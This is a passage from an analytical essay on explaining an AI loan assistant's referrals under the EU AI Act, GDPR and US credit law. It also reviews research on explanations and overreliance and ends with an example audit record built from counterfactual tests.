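The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so the article formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and the amended Act exempts operators of systems already in service by then, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. An applicant who relied on Article 86 today would therefore face a serious objection, although she might still have rights under the GDPR.

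The exemption may not last long for a system built on a language model, because providers retire models regularly and replacing one could well count as a significant change in design. The lender also has no final guidance yet on which systems are high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the European Commission published a draft in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to publish the final version.

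The Omnibus also made it easier to check for discrimination. Companies may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in any AI system, subject to strict safeguards. One condition is that they couldn't do this with other data, including artificial data. A lender should therefore start with pairs of files that differ only in an invented name, and use real applicants' sensitive data only for questions those pairs can't answer. For systems outside the high-risk category, the Omnibus permits these checks but doesn't require them.

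### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has long required lenders to explain refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

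In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, concluded that a lender could not be excused because its algorithm was too complex for it to identify the reasons. In 2023 the agency issued a circular on lenders that simply ticked reasons on its sample form.

Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Lenders still have the duty, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the withdrawal didn't change. Under Regulation B, lenders also shouldn't tick the closest reason on the sample form if it wasn't the factor they used.

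If the officer refuses a referred application, the lender's notice has to reflect what led to the refusal. Suppose she relied on the assistant's label and copied its sentence about the debt-to-income ratio into the notice. The test found that the ratio had little effect on the label, so the notice might give the applicant a wrong reason. The same sentence would be accurate if she had checked the ratio herself and refused the loan because of it, but tests on the model can't show whether she did.

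A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies if the lender based the refusal even partly on a credit report. The Act also covers employers, landlords and insurers, according to the second circular as published in the Federal Register (2024). The small effect of lowering the ratio in a sensitivity test doesn't show that the credit report played no part, so a lender shouldn't use the test to avoid giving the notice the Act requires.

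### Model-risk guidance for banks

Bank supervisors have a broader concern than individual decisions: whether a bank understands and controls the models it relies on. From 2011, American banks followed joint guidance usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, which vendors of explanation software often cite. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), three federal agencies rescinded that guidance on 17 April 2026 and issued a replacement.

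The replacement guidance does not cover the lender's assistant. The bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, states that generative and agentic AI models are outside its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

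These agencies therefore give American banks no model-risk guidance specific to language models. Laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still apply, whatever technology a bank uses. A bank can also choose to follow the guidance's practices for other models, such as testing during development, comparing results with outcomes, monitoring models in use and checking products from outside suppliers. Doing so is sensible, but a vendor who calls it a supervisory requirement for language models is wrong.

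### Which evidence serves which duty

None of these rules names a particular technique, such as Shapley values or sparse autoencoders, and none requires access to a model's activations. The table matches each rule with the evidence that seems most useful for the loan assistant.

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | In force for solely automated decisions | Counterfactual tests on the person's own file |
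| AI Act, Article 13 | Applies to credit systems from 2 December 2027 | Error rates on labelled files, overall and by group; detectors' misses and false alarms |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Formally in force, but of doubtful effect before December 2027 | Counterfactual tests, and evidence of how officers use the label |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | In force; two circulars withdrawn | Counterfactual tests of each proposed reason, and the officer's own notes |
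| US model-risk guidance | Replaced in April 2026; excludes generative AI | None specified; audits and monitoring by choice |

Evidence about discrimination has to come from an audit of many files, and the auditor's report should give the smallest gap between groups that the audit could have detected. A detector's error rates are evidence of reliability but don't explain the reasons for an individual decision.

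Activation analysis is most useful when the lender is investigating a failure. For example, if referrals suddenly rise after a change of model, an engineer with access to the activations might find that the new model misreads dates. The engineer could then test this with counterfactual files. Outsiders can repeat such a test without special tools, so it is better evidence for an auditor than a list of features.

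A test can show that the employment gap affected the answer, but none of these methods can show whether the gap is a fair or lawful reason for a refusal. If women more often have gaps because they cared for children, people could read a faithful explanation of a discriminatory rule without recognising the discrimination.

The methods also can't fully explain to the applicant a result that depended partly on chance, as hers did. The rules described here don't directly cover this situation. The best remedy is to change the process, for example by sending every file with inconsistent answers to an officer without showing the officer a label.

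Finally, tests on the model can't show how much it influenced the officer's decision. The lender could measure this by hiding the REFER label on a random half of its referred files. If officers refused 60% of applicants when they saw the label and 45% when they didn't, the label would have changed about 15 decisions in every 100. The lender would need about 170 files in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

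### Do explanations and warnings improve decisions?

Explanations are supposed to help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using tasks on which people and an AI system were about equally accurate. People did better with the system's advice than alone, but explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

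Explanations from language models can also lead people to rely on wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Supporting explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether or not they were correct. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewriting the explanations to reflect the model's uncertainty brought people's confidence closer to the model's actual accuracy.

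Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 participants. People relied less on wrong advice about routes through a maze when the task was hard and the explanation made the advice much easier to check.

This suggests that the loan officer and the applicant need different explanations. A link to the monthly debt payments in the credit report helps the officer because she can check the figure in seconds. She has less need to know whether the ratio caused the assistant's label, since she has to reach her own decision. The applicant needs to know what caused the result. A link to the credit report wouldn't show that, and it might make a wrong reason more convincing.

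The evidence on warnings is more encouraging. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 people rated the accuracy of genuine and hallucinated answers. A warning about hallucinations made people better at recognising the false answers without significantly reducing their trust in the genuine ones. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with a model's help. When the model expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers.

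Most of these participants were members of the public who did a task once. A loan officer would see warnings all day, many of them false, and a single session can't show whether she would learn to ignore them. She may also assume that a summary without a warning has been verified. The lender should therefore include summaries with known errors in its own trial, some flagged and some not, and count how many of the errors officers catch after several weeks of use.

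### Models interpretable by design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that companies and courts shouldn't rely on explanations of black boxes for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that a separate explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. If the explanation is wrong for 10% of cases, nobody knows whether to trust it in a particular case.

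Rudin also disputes the common assumption that interpretable models are less accurate. She argues that, with careful work, simple models often do as well as complicated ones on data in tables with meaningful columns. In one of her examples, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used.

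The usual reply to Rudin is that loan files contain free text, such as an applicant's letter, that no short list of rules can read. Much of a language model's value comes from handling such text. Rudin's argument is strongest where simple models are equally accurate, which has to be shown for each task. Her objection also applies mainly to explanations that imitate the model with a simpler one. A counterfactual test avoids this weakness because it runs the original model, but it covers only the changes the tester tried.

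The lender can accept much of her argument and still use its language model. It could use the model only to extract facts, such as the length of the gap and the debt-to-income ratio, and then apply published rules to them. If the rules required referral for any gap of more than 12 months or any ratio above 43%, the applicant would be referred on both grounds every time, and the explanation would be exact as long as the extracted facts were right. An officer can check those facts against the documents. If the model extracted the gap correctly in 98% of files and the ratio in 97%, both would be right in about 95%, assuming the errors were independent.

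A drawback of this design is that the rules would ignore the applicant's reason for the gap unless the lender added a field for it, while a language model might have given it some weight. But when a lender must be able to justify a decision, I expect the gain in clarity to outweigh that loss in most cases.

Some researchers are trying to make language models themselves more interpretable. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adds a layer whose units stand for named concepts. When the model classifies text, its answer depends on those concepts, so an analyst can see and change each one's contribution. When it generates text, it also needs unnamed units to write fluently, so the named concepts don't fully explain its output.

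Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took another approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small models in which most weights are zero, so each part connects to only a few others. The resulting circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark in code, were small enough for people to follow. However, these models need far more computing power than ordinary ones of the same ability. Neither approach yet produces a practical substitute for the models that companies rent.

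### A record for the loan file

Whichever design the lender chooses, it should record its evidence soon after the decision, because nobody can rerun the tests once the provider retires the model. The lender should keep the original prompt, every altered file and all the answers, and protect them like any other applicant data.

If the officer's refusal rested on the assistant's referral, the applicant could receive a short explanation: "The main reason was the 14-month gap in your employment. When we removed it from your file, the system referred the application in 31 of 100 tests instead of 82." An auditor would need the fuller record:

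| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the employment gap cause the assistant to answer REFER on this file? |
| System | The model's full version name, the lender's instructions, all six documents as sent, the settings and the dates of the runs |
| Unchanged file | REFER in 82 of 100 runs (95% interval 73% to 88%) |
| Gap removed | REFER in 31 of 100 runs, a change of −51 points (−63 to −39) |
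| Ratio below the limit | REFER in 78 of 100 runs, a change of −4 points (−15 to +7), although the assistant cited the ratio in 32 of its 82 referrals |
| Another applicant name | REFER in 79 of 100 runs, a change of −3 points (−14 to +8) |
| Letter moved to the end | REFER in 61 of 100 runs, a change of −21 points (−33 to −9) |
| Finding | The gap greatly increased the chance of referral. The tests do not support the ratio as a separate reason while the gap is present. |
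| Still unknown | What caused the remaining 31 referrals; whether the ratio matters without the gap; whether names affect decisions across many files; why document order matters; how the model computed the answer; how far the officer relied on it |
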